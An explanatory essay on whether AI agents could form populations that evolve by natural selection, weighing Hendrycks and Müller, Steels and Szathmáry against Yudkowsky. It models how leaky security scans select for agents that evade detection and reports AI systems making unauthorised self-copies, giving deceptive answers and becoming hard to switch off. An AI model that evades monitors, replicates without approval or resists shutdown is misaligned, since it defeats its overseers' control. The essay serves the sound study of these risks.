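# Population size, generation time and heritability needed for natural selection among AI agents

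## What natural selection requires, and what would count as a population of AI agents

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common in a population because the individuals that have them leave more offspring. Biologists developed the theory for plants and animals, but it does not depend on DNA. The novelist Samuel Butler extended the idea to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, published in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. The question today is whether it applies to AI agents, programs in which a large language model (a neural network trained on vast amounts of text) works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a command line. People who run agents start, duplicate and delete them all the time, and an agent with access to a server could start another agent like itself. If some agents leave more copies than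 others, and the copies resemble the originals, the population could change in directions that nobody chose.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that selection may become a dominant force in AI development and will tend to favour selfish systems. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, replied that humans still decide which systems to build and release, much as breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Much of this dispute depends on quantities, because selection can be present in a population but too weak to matter if there are few individuals, generations are long, or offspring only loosely resemble their parents.

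Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), who warn about what they call evolvable AI, distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria and decide which systems to copy. In the ecosystem scenario, selection happens through survival and copying in an open environment, and nobody controls reproduction. In a letter responding to them, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call the distinction useful but hard to use in governance without measurable thresholds. The thresholds they propose are prohibitions, such as one on unsupervised self-deployment, and required safeguards, such as sandboxed execution and shutdown tests. They don't specify a population size or generation time that would be cause for concern.

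### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual starting point is a short list from the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*. A population evolves by natural selection while three things hold:

1. Individuals differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance).

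Lewontin held that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, and he applied these principles to molecules, cells and whole populations. The principles don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be inherited through culture as well as genes. They also don't require scarcity. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and the strain that divides faster makes up a growing share of the total.

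Lewontin later reworded the third condition, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith explains why in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height runs in families. Average height will rise even if height makes no difference to anyone's fitness in the next generation. So the trait has to be heritable, but fitness does not. Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* interprets the later version to mean that if the three conditions hold for some trait, we should expect that trait to evolve.

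The three conditions do not require variation to be random, and a person can do the selecting. Boudry and Friederich note that breeders who select dogs for meekness satisfy all three conditions but produce animals that are the opposite of ruthless. They also point out that a population can meet the conditions to varying degrees. Showing that AI systems meet them therefore does not establish what selection would favour or how strong it would be.

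The bacteria illustrate the second gap. Two strains start from equal numbers with unlimited nutrients. If one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 20.01 minutes, all three conditions hold, and after a day the faster strain is ahead by about 2.5 percent. If the slower strain takes 40 minutes instead, the conditions hold in the same way, but after a day the faster strain outnumbers it by nearly 70 billion to one.

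A change in the environment can also change the strength of selection, even if the individuals stay the same. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments on RNA, a molecule that can replicate with the help of an enzyme. In the presence of an inhibitor, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the inhibitor, both took 1.0 minute, so the mutant had no advantage. Likewise, an AI agent that is good at finding cheap computing power would have an advantage only where computing power is hard to get.

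### Individuals, parents and copies when the agent is software

Individuals and their parents are harder to identify among AI agents than among deer, because an agent consists of parts that people, or the agents themselves, can copy separately. The weight file holds the numbers that the neural network learned in training. The instructions are text that the model reads before it starts a task. The memory consists of notes from earlier work that the agent can reread, and the tools are programs it can call, some of which it may have written. Thousands of agents can run from one weight file at the same time with different instructions and memories.

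A running instance is one such assembly at work. A stored model is the weight file on a disk, from which any number of instances can start. A lineage is an agent together with the copies descended from it. The first two fit a distinction made by the philosopher of biology David Hull, who called the thing that meets the environment as a whole the interactor and the thing that passes on its structure through copying the replicator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* uses individual deer as an example of interactors. Among AI agents, the running instance is the interactor, because it finds customers or runs out of money. The replicators are the files it runs from.

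Writers on AI identity have drawn the boundaries of an individual in other ways. Jan Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* compares language models to Pando, an aspen clone in Utah with around 47,000 genetically identical trunks on one root system. Someone cutting down trees would count each trunk as an individual, while someone studying their genes would count the whole grove as one. Kulveit sees the same ambiguity in AI, where the individual could be a single conversation, all the conversations that run on the same weights, or a family of models that keeps its name and character through updates. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), Beckmann and Butlin compare "virtual instances" with two views that treat personas as the individuals, one tying the persona to the instance and the other to the model.

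These proposals are about identity and moral status, questions that may have no single right answer. Counting individuals for natural selection is a narrower problem. Drift and selection depend on how many instances are copied or deleted independently, so the useful unit is the *independently reproducing agent*, an AI instance whose copying or deletion is decided separately from that of other instances.

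The number of individuals in a population of AI agents depends on which trait is being considered. If a chatbot has a million open conversations, all of them end when the developer retires the model, so they count as one individual for any trait encoded in the weights. Now suppose that a thousand firms each run an agent on those same weights, each with its own instructions and memory, and that agents which do well serve as templates for new ones while the others disappear. For traits encoded in the instructions, there may be as many as a thousand individuals.

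An agent reproduces when heritable parts of it go into a new agent. It need not do the copying itself, so a person who duplicates an agent's folder has given that agent offspring. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Arend Hintze (2026) notes that viruses evolve even though they rely on their hosts for all the machinery of replication, and that no known organism builds itself without outside help.

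Some events resemble natural selection without meeting all its requirements. Deleting weak agents without starting new ones is culling, which Godfrey-Smith treats as at most a part of natural selection. Model upgrades are harder to classify. Boudry and Friederich observe that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the biologist Paul Rainey (2026) describes today's large language models as persisting without descent, because their makers retrain and update them and improvements accumulate, but no parent leaves offspring. He contrasts them with possible AI lineages that would replicate and vary on their own, but concedes that even for these lineages, the blurred line between evolution and design raises the question of what counts as reproduction.

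What a copy inherits depends on the method of copying. Hintze distinguishes five for language models:

- Copying the weight file costs almost nothing and introduces no differences at all.
- A model can write out a "genome", a program that trains a new model to write the same program. Slips in the writing become heritable differences, and each generation costs a full training run.
- The weights can themselves serve as the genome if the model's output directs how to alter them, at the price of a file copy.
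- A parent can teach a child from samples of its own text, which for a real model takes billions of tokens (word fragments) and days of processor time.
- A copy can receive the weights and then further training on a body of text that it inherits and varies.

Hintze concludes from the first of these that a model which replicates by copying its own file does not evolve. That is right for the descendants of a single file, and it is why Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as a marginal case of selection. But if several different models copy themselves exactly and one does so faster, its share will rise, as in Lewontin's broth. With exact copying, selection can sort the variants that already exist, but it stops once no variation remains.

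An agent can also pass on more than its weights. Rana and Singh list prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters (small files that adjust a model's behaviour without replacing it). All of these can vary while the weights stay fixed, and an agent's copies can directly inherit a memory it writes while working. In its release on the work of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, the Hungarian research network HUN-REN stresses that evolvable AI, unlike organisms, could inherit acquired traits and improve by design without waiting for useful mutations.

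Agents can also acquire parts from unrelated agents. If an agent takes a tool from one and an adapter from another, it has different parents for different traits, and its ancestry no longer forms a simple tree. Boudry and Friederich think that selection weakens as this sharing increases. They may be right, but for a single trait one can often still ask where an agent got it and how many others got it from the same source.

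### The basic terms

In one hypothetical case, a thousand agents earn money, rent their own server time and start copies of themselves when they can afford to. Some have instructions that lead them to spend less than the others.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection coefficient (*s*) | The proportional advantage in copies left per generation that a variant has over its rivals | Thrifty agents leave 105 copies for every 100 that the same number of other agents leave, so *s* = 0.05 |
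| Drift | Change in how common a variant is that comes from chance in which agents leave copies | A fire destroys a data centre that happened to host most of the thrifty agents |
| Effective population size (*Ne*) | The size of an idealised population that would show as much drift as the real one | Ten firms own a hundred agents each and keep or scrap them all together, so *Ne* is nearer 10 than 1,000 |
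| Fixation | The point at which every member of the population carries a variant | All thousand agents have the thrifty instructions |
| Generation time | The average time between an agent's start and the start of its copies, including the time needed to obtain computing resources | Copying the files takes ten minutes and earning the rent takes six days, so a generation lasts about six days |
| Heritability | The share of the variation in a trait that is due to inherited differences | Inherited instructions account for 40 percent of the variance in spending, and the luck of which jobs come in for the rest, so heritability is 0.4 |
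| Mutation | Any heritable difference between a copy and its parent that nobody designed as an improvement | An agent summarises its instructions for a copy and loses a line about spending limits, and the copy's own copies lack the line too |

A *sweep* is the rise of an advantageous variant from rarity to fixation. *Copying fidelity* is how often, or how exactly, a copy matches its parent. If a designer, human or AI, rewrites the instructions expecting the new version to do better, the change is *directed variation* rather than mutation.

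Generation time affects fitness as well as the pace of change. Godfrey-Smith gives a case in which every individual splits into exactly two, but type A splits every day and type B every second day. Every individual has the same number of offspring, yet after ten days one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32. Fitness in populations like this has to be compared by growth per unit of time, which here is a factor of 2 per day for A and about 1.41 for B.

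Besides the share of variance, biologists use a second measure of heritability, the slope of the line that best predicts offspring from parents. The slope is how many points above average offspring are likely to be for each point their parent is above average. With ordinary genes the two measures agree and lie between zero and one, but they can differ in other systems of inheritance. If each agent told its copies to go twice as far as it had gone itself, the slope would be two, although a share of variance cannot exceed one.

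### The Price equation, with five agents

The Price equation, named after George Price, is an exact piece of bookkeeping for how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next. In the form that Godfrey-Smith gives, it reads:

change in the average of Z = Cov(w, Z) + E_w(ΔZ)

Z is a parent's trait value, and w is its relative fitness, the number of copies it leaves divided by the average number per parent. The first term is the covariance between w and Z, which is positive when parents with higher values of Z tend to leave more copies. ΔZ is the average trait value of a parent's copies minus the parent's own value. The second term, the transmission term, is the average of ΔZ across parents, weighted by relative fitness, so a parent that leaves no copies contributes nothing.

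Take five agents, and let Z be the percentage of its budget that an agent spends on extra servers. The copy counts are invented.

| Agent | Z | Copies left | Z of each copy, if copying is exact | Z of each copy, if it inherits half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | – | – |
| B | 20 | 1 | 20 | 25 |
| C | 30 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 40 | 1 | 40 | 35 |
| E | 50 | 2 | 50 | 40 |

The average of Z among the parents is 30. They leave one copy each on average, so relative fitness equals the number of copies. The covariance is the average, across the five agents, of each agent's departure from average fitness times its departure from average Z. This product is (−1) × (−20) = 20 for A, 1 × 20 = 20 for E, and zero for the other three, so the covariance is 40/5 = 8. If copying is exact, the transmission term is zero and the average should rise by 8, from 30 to 38. The copies have values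 of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 50, which do average 38.

Suppose that half of an agent's spending habit lies in its instructions, which the copies receive, and half in a memory file, which they do not. Each copy then ends up halfway between its parent and the original average of 30. The copy of B is 5 points above its parent, the copy of C is level with its parent, the copy of D is 5 points below, and the two copies of E are each 10 points below. Those differences total −20 across the five copies, so the transmission term is −4. The average rises by 8 − 4 = 4, to 34. The slope of copies on parents is 0.5, and the average rises half as much as it would have with exact copying. Animal breeders use this relation in their own, simpler equation.

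High heritability doesn't guarantee change, though. If each copy inherits its parent's value in full, but the company that hosts the agents then cuts every new copy's spending by 8 points, the slope is 1, the covariance is still 8, the transmission term is −8, and the average stays at 30. Godfrey-Smith discusses a case of this kind, which he credits to Robert Brandon, where heritability is 0.74 and the population does not change. This is a practical possibility for AI agents, because a developer who resets a trait in every new copy can cancel selection on it without controlling which agents reproduce.

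The equation also doesn't identify causes. Agent E may have left two copies because its extra servers made it more productive, in which case there was selection for spending. E may instead have been copied because customers wanted its excellent code, and the spending came along with that trait, or it may have been lucky. Godfrey-Smith therefore requires that differences in the trait be part of the cause of the differences in reproduction, which a covariance alone can't establish. In a group of five, luck is a serious alternative explanation. If a lottery picked the parent for each of the five places in the next generation, with equal chances for all and exact copying, the average would reach 38 or more about 14 percent of the time.

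With five thousand agents, chance alone would hardly ever move the average that far. The first thing to find out is therefore how many agents reproduce independently, because that number determines how large an advantage must be for selection to outweigh drift.

The equation also covers only a single generation, so a rise of 4 points could take an hour or a year, depending on how long a generation lasts. Hendrycks argues that the number of generations matters, not absolute time, and that AI systems could go through several in minutes. That may be true of copying files. It is less clear for an agent that has to earn or find the hardware for its copies while the prices, rules and rival models around it keep changing. We therefore also need to know how fast agents reproduce compared with how fast their environment changes.

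The transmission term raises the last question, how faithfully agents pass on the traits that affect copying. If fidelity is too low, each generation loses what the one before it gained. With perfect fidelity, selection stops once it has used up the existing variants, unless someone supplies new ones.

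## The view that the conditions are met or soon will be

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, thinks we can predict how natural selection will act on AI systems without knowing how engineers will build them. He notes that people predicted eclipses before they understood gravity and developed the theory of evolution before they knew about DNA. If AI systems vary, inherit traits and spread at different rates, some of their future traits should be predictable too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, states that "the conditions for natural selection apply to AIs." Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are more cautious about the present. In *Evolvable AI*, they argue that AI systems that can evolve may soon emerge from current trends, and that the debate about AI risk has paid too little attention to this possibility.

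### Variation, retention and differences in fitness

Hendrycks expects there to be many AI agents, with variation among them. A single system could be the only one if it went from incompetent to all-powerful almost overnight, before anyone had built rivals, but he thinks a gradual spread is more likely. He also expects many agents because several can work in parallel and because customers want different things. An army wants agents for defence, a company wants them for profit, and a private user wants an assistant suited to their own needs. The agents could differ in their goals, their planning ability and their internal models of the world.

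Some of the variation would come from instructions. In one of his hypothetical stories, most companies tell their agents not to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its agents not to get caught. An agent with the looser instruction may seldom break the law, but it does better than the others whenever breaking it would help and nobody would notice.

Hendrycks also cites the geneticist R. A. Fisher's theorem that the rate of adaptation is proportional to variation. The theorem is specifically about heritable variation in fitness. Suppose that half the agents leave 1.1 copies on average, the other half leave 0.9, and copying is exact. The variance in fitness is 0.01, and one generation of selection raises average fitness by 1 percent. If the two halves leave 1.2 and 0.8 copies, the variance is 0.04 and average fitness rises by 4 percent. Differences that don't affect how many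 copies agents leave add nothing to this variance, so we can't infer how fast agents would adapt from a long list of ways in which they will differ.

The inheritance condition, which Hendrycks calls retention, requires new versions to resemble earlier ones. He says it does not require reproduction. He counts direct copies, modified versions of an old system, AIs designed or trained by other AIs, and AIs that imitate their predecessors' behaviour. Even a model that a company trains from scratch qualifies, because developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before.

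He also requires only that the similarity between parents and copies be above zero. That may be enough for selection to happen, but how much selection changes a population depends on the degree of similarity. Copies that kept only 1 percent of their parents' advantage in a trait would meet his condition, but the population's average would rise by a hundredth of what exact copying gives. Similarity can also differ from trait to trait. A company that borrows a rival's architecture may reproduce the architecture almost exactly but the rival model's tendency to deceive hardly at all.

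The last condition is differences in fitness. Hendrycks uses "fitness" to mean how widely an AI system propagates, whether people buy, copy or imitate it. Useful systems will spread, and so will systems that only seem useful. People reward a model for answers they believe to be true, so a model that knows more than they do may gain by giving the answers they expect. In his example, one AI is easy to switch off and another is so tightly integrated into daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. The second is more likely to remain in use, even if nobody intended that and the AI has no wish to survive.

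Hendrycks calls such traits selfish if they spread a system's information at the expense of others, intentionally or not. By this definition, an AI that leaves a worker jobless has often behaved selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also counts as selfish AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. The definition covers a good deal of ordinary commercial success, so a prediction that selfish AIs will spread is less alarming than it sounds until we know which kind of selfishness is meant.

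Hendrycks thinks some developers will build unselfish AI systems, but that less scrupulous competitors will outcompete them. His historical evidence is the change from hand-written programs to learned ones. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and the same algorithm could learn Go, but its reasoning was much harder to follow. The example shows a less inspectable design replacing a more inspectable one, but engineers knowingly traded transparency for performance, so it isn't evidence that selection can override the wishes of the people doing the choosing. Hendrycks also makes the outcome depend on competition, and allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent it.

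### What counts as a population, and how long a generation lasts

For Hendrycks, the individuals in the population are sometimes agents that companies have adapted to their own tasks, sometimes products, and sometimes whole approaches to building AI. His most detailed example of evolution in technology is the web browser. Early browsers such as Mosaic could show only simple pages, and later ones added video, tabs and extensions. People abandoned Internet Explorer as it became slow and incompatible with many websites, and Microsoft moved to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. In this example the individuals are a handful of products, a download counts as propagation, and a rival's imitation counts as inheritance. Small changes arrive weekly and large ones over years.

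He puts the rate for AI far higher. AI agents could copy their own code, edit it and deploy the result as fast as the hardware allows, making "hundreds or thousands" of modifications per hour. Millions or billions of generations could fit into a human lifetime.

These ranges roughly agree. Over 80 years, 100 generations an hour comes to about 70 million generations, and 1,000 an hour to about 700 million. Reaching a billion would require a new generation every 2.5 seconds, and reaching a million would require one every 42 minutes.

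The numbers come from a story that Hendrycks labels hypothetical and speculative, so they are only illustrations. They also start from a count of edits, but an edit begins a new generation only if the edited agent leaves copies of its own. Selection can't favour a good edit until the edit has affected copying. If an agent's advantage is winning more customers, 2.5 seconds is too short for the advantage to show.

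There is a further difficulty, which I think matters more than the exact figures.

With browsers and chess programs, people choose among products over months or years. Generations of a few minutes require agents that copy and modify themselves without waiting for people. The argument that selection will be fast therefore depends on today's market turning into a population of such agents. Hendrycks describes how this could happen. Companies check their agents' work carefully at first, stop checking after months or years without a mistake, and eventually give the agents vague goals, bank accounts and control over other AIs. This process is plausible, but its pace depends on companies and their customers rather than on how fast a computer can copy a file.

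Hendrycks argues that AI could change rapidly and offspring could still resemble their parents, because only adjacent versions have to be similar. A population could change radically within a year through many small steps and still inherit its traits at each step.

### Evolvable AI, in the hands of breeders or in an ecosystem

In an April 2026 paper in *PNAS*, Müller and colleagues define evolvable AI as AI systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". Under this definition, a prompt, an adapter or a method of learning could evolve, not just a whole model.

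Müller studies the evolution of viruses, and Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels. Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), about the rare occasions when life acquired new forms of heredity and new levels of individuality. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest that evolvable AI could bring another such transition.

The breeder scenario already exists. Programmers have used genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary candidate solutions and keep the best, since the 1960s. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, lists several recent cases from the paper. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt evolve the prompts that people give to language models. AutoML-Zero started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas of machine learning. In all of these, people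 chose the test and controlled what the program could copy.

In the ecosystem scenario, a variant succeeds by spreading, persisting, taking resources or evading restrictions, rather than by passing a test someone wrote. Müller and colleagues argue that selfish replication in such settings reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. Their evidence includes digital organisms such as those in Tierra, a virtual world more than thirty years old in which parasitic programs evolved.

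Many real cases would fall between the two. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published the weights, and users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes the three as writing that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", though he sees it as breeding by many people. The three also point out that selection acts at several stages. A company may select a model for docility, and then social media platforms may favour the versions that hold people's attention, while attackers favour the ones that are good at attacking.

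Proponents of this view don't regard breeding AI as safe. Farmers have selected plants and animals for traits such as larger fruit and more milk, which don't help a tomato or a cow escape from the farm. By contrast, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that developers will probably select AI for cognitive ability, and that a more able system may be better at deceiving the people who control it.

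Breeders also have to judge a complex system by its behaviour. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that this limits how well anyone can test for rare catastrophic failures. For example, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in 10,000 test runs. This is a good reason to distrust a clean test record, but it applies to any complex system, evolved or not.

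On this view, harm doesn't require great intelligence. The rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals, and cyanobacteria unintentionally made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life by releasing oxygen. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that AI systems and people use some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator would eventually divert some that people need.

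The April paper, as The Brighter Side of News reports, acknowledged that known agents could not fully replicate themselves, that people still maintained the systems, and that deployment policies limited open-ended evolution. By July, Müller and colleagues cited AI systems that had replicated without an explicit prompt, and others that had made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They agree that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but think it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario. Such replication removes one obstacle, but selection would still require the copies to differ in heritable ways and to survive long enough outside the laboratory for those differences to affect how many further copies they leave.

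### Why AI might evolve faster than organisms

An AI agent can pass on what it learns, because its copies can receive its memory file. Organisms usually can't do this through their genes. A blacksmith's children, for example, don't inherit the muscles their parent built up at work. Biologists call the inheritance of such acquired traits Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, and The Brighter Side of News lists it among the reasons the paper gives for expecting AI to evolve quickly.

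AI systems can also exchange ready-made parts. Developers can add an adapter to a model or merge the weights of several models, and an agent can take code from a public library. The closest biological parallel is horizontal gene transfer, in which a bacterium picks up a gene, for example for antibiotic resistance, from an unrelated lineage. Such exchanges can save a great deal of time. If two useful changes each arise by chance once in a million copies, both will arise in the same copy only once in a trillion. If agents can trade parts, each change can arise in a different lineage and a single exchange can combine them.

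AI systems could also improve by design. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how a language model might predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find and incorporate the code. Experimental systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, already do part of this under human supervision. If one in 10,000 random edits is useful, compared with one in 10 deliberate edits, a lineage that edits deliberately needs, on average, a thousandth as many attempts to find a useful one.

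The argument seems right that all of this would increase the supply of useful variants, but a larger supply doesn't necessarily make generations shorter. An agent with an excellent new tool may still need a week to earn the money for its next copy, and the tool will spread by descent no faster than that. If other agents copied the tool directly, it could spread faster, and its own rate of copying would matter more than the agents' generation time.

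### How imperfect containment selects for escape

Müller and colleagues base their most distinctive warning on an analogy with antibiotic resistance. A drug that kills most of the bacteria in a patient leaves the resistant ones, which then multiply without competition. They argue that any attempt to control evolvable AI, "unless 100% efficient" (quoted in Boudry), will likewise select for the ability to get around the control.

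In a hypothetical population of 10,000 self-copying agents, 10 have a heritable trait that helps them hide. A security scan deletes 99 percent of ordinary agents but only 50 percent of those with the trait. After each scan, the survivors multiply at equal rates until there are 10,000 again.

| Scan | Ordinary survivors | Evasive survivors | Evasive share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 4.8% |
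| 2 | 95 | 238 | 71% |
| 3 | 29 | 3,572 | 99.2% |

Suppose one agent in 1,000 can evade a scan, its copies inherit the ability, and each scan deletes 99 percent of ordinary agents but only half of evasive ones. The first scan deletes 99 percent of the population, but the third deletes only 64 percent with the same scanner, because most of the remaining agents are by then evasive. An evasive agent is 50 times as likely to survive as an ordinary one, so with one scan per generation the selection coefficient is 49, which is very large. A weaker scan that deleted 20 percent of ordinary agents and 10 percent of evasive ones would take 59 rounds to bring the evasive share to half. Strict but leaky control therefore produces resistance much faster than lax control does.

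The example assumes that some agents already have the evasive trait, or acquire it before the scans wipe out the population, and that their copies inherit it. The survivors must also multiply about 95-fold after the first scan to restore the population. If agents only double between scans, the ordinary ones disappear after a few rounds, while the evasive ones just replace themselves on average and eventually die out by chance. If the scan caught 60 percent of evasive agents instead of 50, their numbers would shrink by a fifth each round.

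Containment can therefore succeed without being perfect, as long as even the most evasive variant leaves fewer than one surviving copy per agent on average until none are left. Public health campaigns eradicated smallpox without preventing every infection, though Boudry notes that it is the only human infectious disease we have eradicated. Müller and colleagues' warning is most convincing where agents multiply quickly between rounds of control and can find new ways to hide.

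Their proposed safeguards are meant to prevent such a population from forming. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that they want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised, "absolute and complete". According to The Brighter Side of News, more specific measures include human approval before an AI system deploys or hosts itself, checks on the origin of adapters and merged models, and routine tests that penalise deception.

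### The numbers behind the case

In his argument for the three conditions, Hendrycks gives no minimum population beyond more than one agent, no minimum fidelity beyond some resemblance, and no estimate of a selection coefficient. His numbers all concern speed: hundreds or thousands of modifications per hour, generations that take minutes, millions or billions of generations in a lifetime, and a suggestion that changes that take thousands of years in nature could take one year among AIs.

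The abstract of *Evolvable AI* and the authors' reply to Boudry contain no figures for population size, copying speed or fidelity. In the release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming" but gives no rate. The only exact requirement is that containment be 100 percent effective. Müller and colleagues propose a different kind of threshold, the level of complexity at which AI systems could evolve towards still greater complexity. They think this may be a more important milestone than artificial general intelligence, which they call arbitrary, but they don't propose a way to measure complexity or a level at which to worry.

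Müller and colleagues defend acting before anyone has such numbers. Any guess about timing deserves only limited confidence, because AI companies disclose little and progress may accelerate itself. They appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is a good argument for measures that impose little burden, such as requiring a person's approval before an agent deploys itself, but a weaker one for absolute control over all copying, which would be hard to reconcile with letting people download and modify models freely. Whether that restriction is justified depends partly on how likely AI agents are to form a population that is large enough, and reproduces quickly and faithfully enough, for natural selection to occur.

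## The view that the conditions are far from met

A population can satisfy Lewontin's three conditions and still evolve too little for anyone to notice. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument about companies and tiny self-copying machines in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), and it also applies to software. Boudry and Friederich raise a separate objection specific to AI, which is that people control which systems get copied and mostly prefer obedient ones. On either argument, AI is far from the kind of evolution that produced wolves and viruses.

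### What cumulative selection requires

Yudkowsky was responding to the claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. He asked how much pressure there would be. By the Price equation, that depends on the covariance between a trait and reproduction, and competition alone doesn't guarantee any covariance. He thinks that for selection to build complex adaptations, a population needs large differences in both traits and reproduction, a lasting correlation between the two, and faithful inheritance. Births must also keep replacing a good part of the population, and these conditions must hold for many generations.

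Corporations compete, occasionally spin off new companies and sometimes go bankrupt. But much of a company's character comes from its senior staff, and a company can't copy its chief executive into a spin-off. If a company's descendants hardly resemble it after four generations, selection that acted earlier than that has almost no remaining effect.

The five agents in the Price equation example show why. Selection added 8 points to their average spending, but copies that received only the instructions fell halfway back to the starting average of 30. If selection adds another 8 points in every generation, the average will be 4 points above the start after one generation, then 6, 7 and 7.5, and will never reach 8. With exact copying, it would rise 32 points in four generations.

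DNA picks up only about one error per hundred million bases per generation. A gene with a 3 percent advantage therefore lasts long enough to spread, which Yudkowsky estimates takes 768 generations, and another gene that depends on it can then arise. In the comments on his essay, one reader suggested that business plans evolve even if corporations don't, and another doubted that people copy plans accurately enough. An AI agent's business plan can be a text file, which can be copied exactly. Poor inheritance is therefore a strong reason to doubt that natural selection acts on companies, and perhaps on models that a company trains from scratch, but a weak reason to doubt that it acts on agents that use their own files to start copies of themselves.

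The number of generations is a more serious obstacle. If a network has room for a million agents, a single agent and its descendants can fill it in 20 doublings. After that, a new agent can start only when an old one stops. If 5 percent of agents stop each day, it takes 20 days to replace as many agents as the network holds. Lewontin's bacteria showed that selection doesn't need scarcity, but without deaths it can act only over the few generations before the broth runs out. In Yudkowsky's extreme case, nanodevices eat the whole Earth and then sit idle, and less than one further generation may pass before the Sun dies.

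### Why near-perfect copying removes the variation

When agents copy themselves exactly, selection can act only on the variants that already exist, and it can quickly remove most of that variation. Suppose three variants of an agent start in equal numbers and leave 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 exact copies per generation. After 50 generations, the variant that leaves 1.2 copies makes up nearly 99 percent of the population. The average has risen from 1.1 copies to almost 1.2, and it can't exceed 1.2 because no better variant exists.

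Selection hardly changes a trait that varies little among agents, even if the differences predict reproduction very well. The five agents spent between 10 and 50 percent of their budgets on servers, and the covariance between spending and number of copies was 8. If they had spent between 29.98 and 30.02 percent and left the same numbers of copies, the correlation would still be 0.89, but the covariance would be only 0.008, so average spending would hardly change.

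This suggests a way to prevent evolution on purpose. Yudkowsky describes a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt the instructions of self-copying devices so that one wrong bit scrambles all of them. An error would then produce a device that doesn't work instead of one that might work differently.

Errors in assembly could still pass from parent to offspring, but Yudkowsky expects them to have little effect on the rate of copying. In his example, a device copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and a defect shortens each copying by a hundred-thousandth of a second. The defective line would need about 3,200 years of uninterrupted doubling to double its numbers relative to the others. At that rate, the descendants of a single device would outnumber the atoms in the visible universe in about three days.

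In the equivalent for AI, hosts would refuse any weight file whose digital fingerprint differs from the approved one. One reader suggested such a check for nanodevices, and another replied that the check itself might fail and let altered instructions through. A fault in a decryption routine, by contrast, would leave the device with no usable instructions. Neither method would prevent variation in an agent that keeps rewriting its memory or its prompts. Another reader pointed out that computer viruses already get around encryption in a similar way, typically by altering themselves after decryption.

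### At most one bit per generation

In a second essay, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky described a limit on how much information selection can contribute, which he traced to the geneticist Motoo Kimura. One bit here means eliminating half the possibilities. If a fraction *p* of a generation leaves copies, selection supplies at most log₂(1/*p*) bits. The limit is 1 bit if half the agents leave no copies, and 3 bits if two parents have 16 offspring and only 2 survive to breed.

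The limit applies to all the useful variants in the population combined. The actual amount is lower because some deaths are due to chance. At 1 bit per generation, 30 generations supply at most 30 bits, which is enough to pick one possibility out of about a billion. As computer text, 30 bits is less than four characters. A thousand generations would supply at most 125 characters, or roughly twenty words.

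Selection alone therefore can't produce a sophisticated program in 30 generations, but it can filter programs that already exist. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about corporations, where people contribute designs that would take a thousand bits to specify and bankruptcy adds a few more bits. The limit applies only to selection's contribution, so a population of AI agents could change much faster if designers or the agents themselves supplied new versions.

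Yudkowsky also tried to calculate how much useful DNA a species can maintain against copying errors, and got 25 megabytes for humans. His own simulation contradicted this. After another programmer, Wei Dai, rewrote the simulation and found that the maximum rises steeply as errors become rarer, Yudkowsky advised people not to cite the calculation. He had assumed that each death removes one harmful mutation, but the individuals that die tend to carry more harmful mutations than average.

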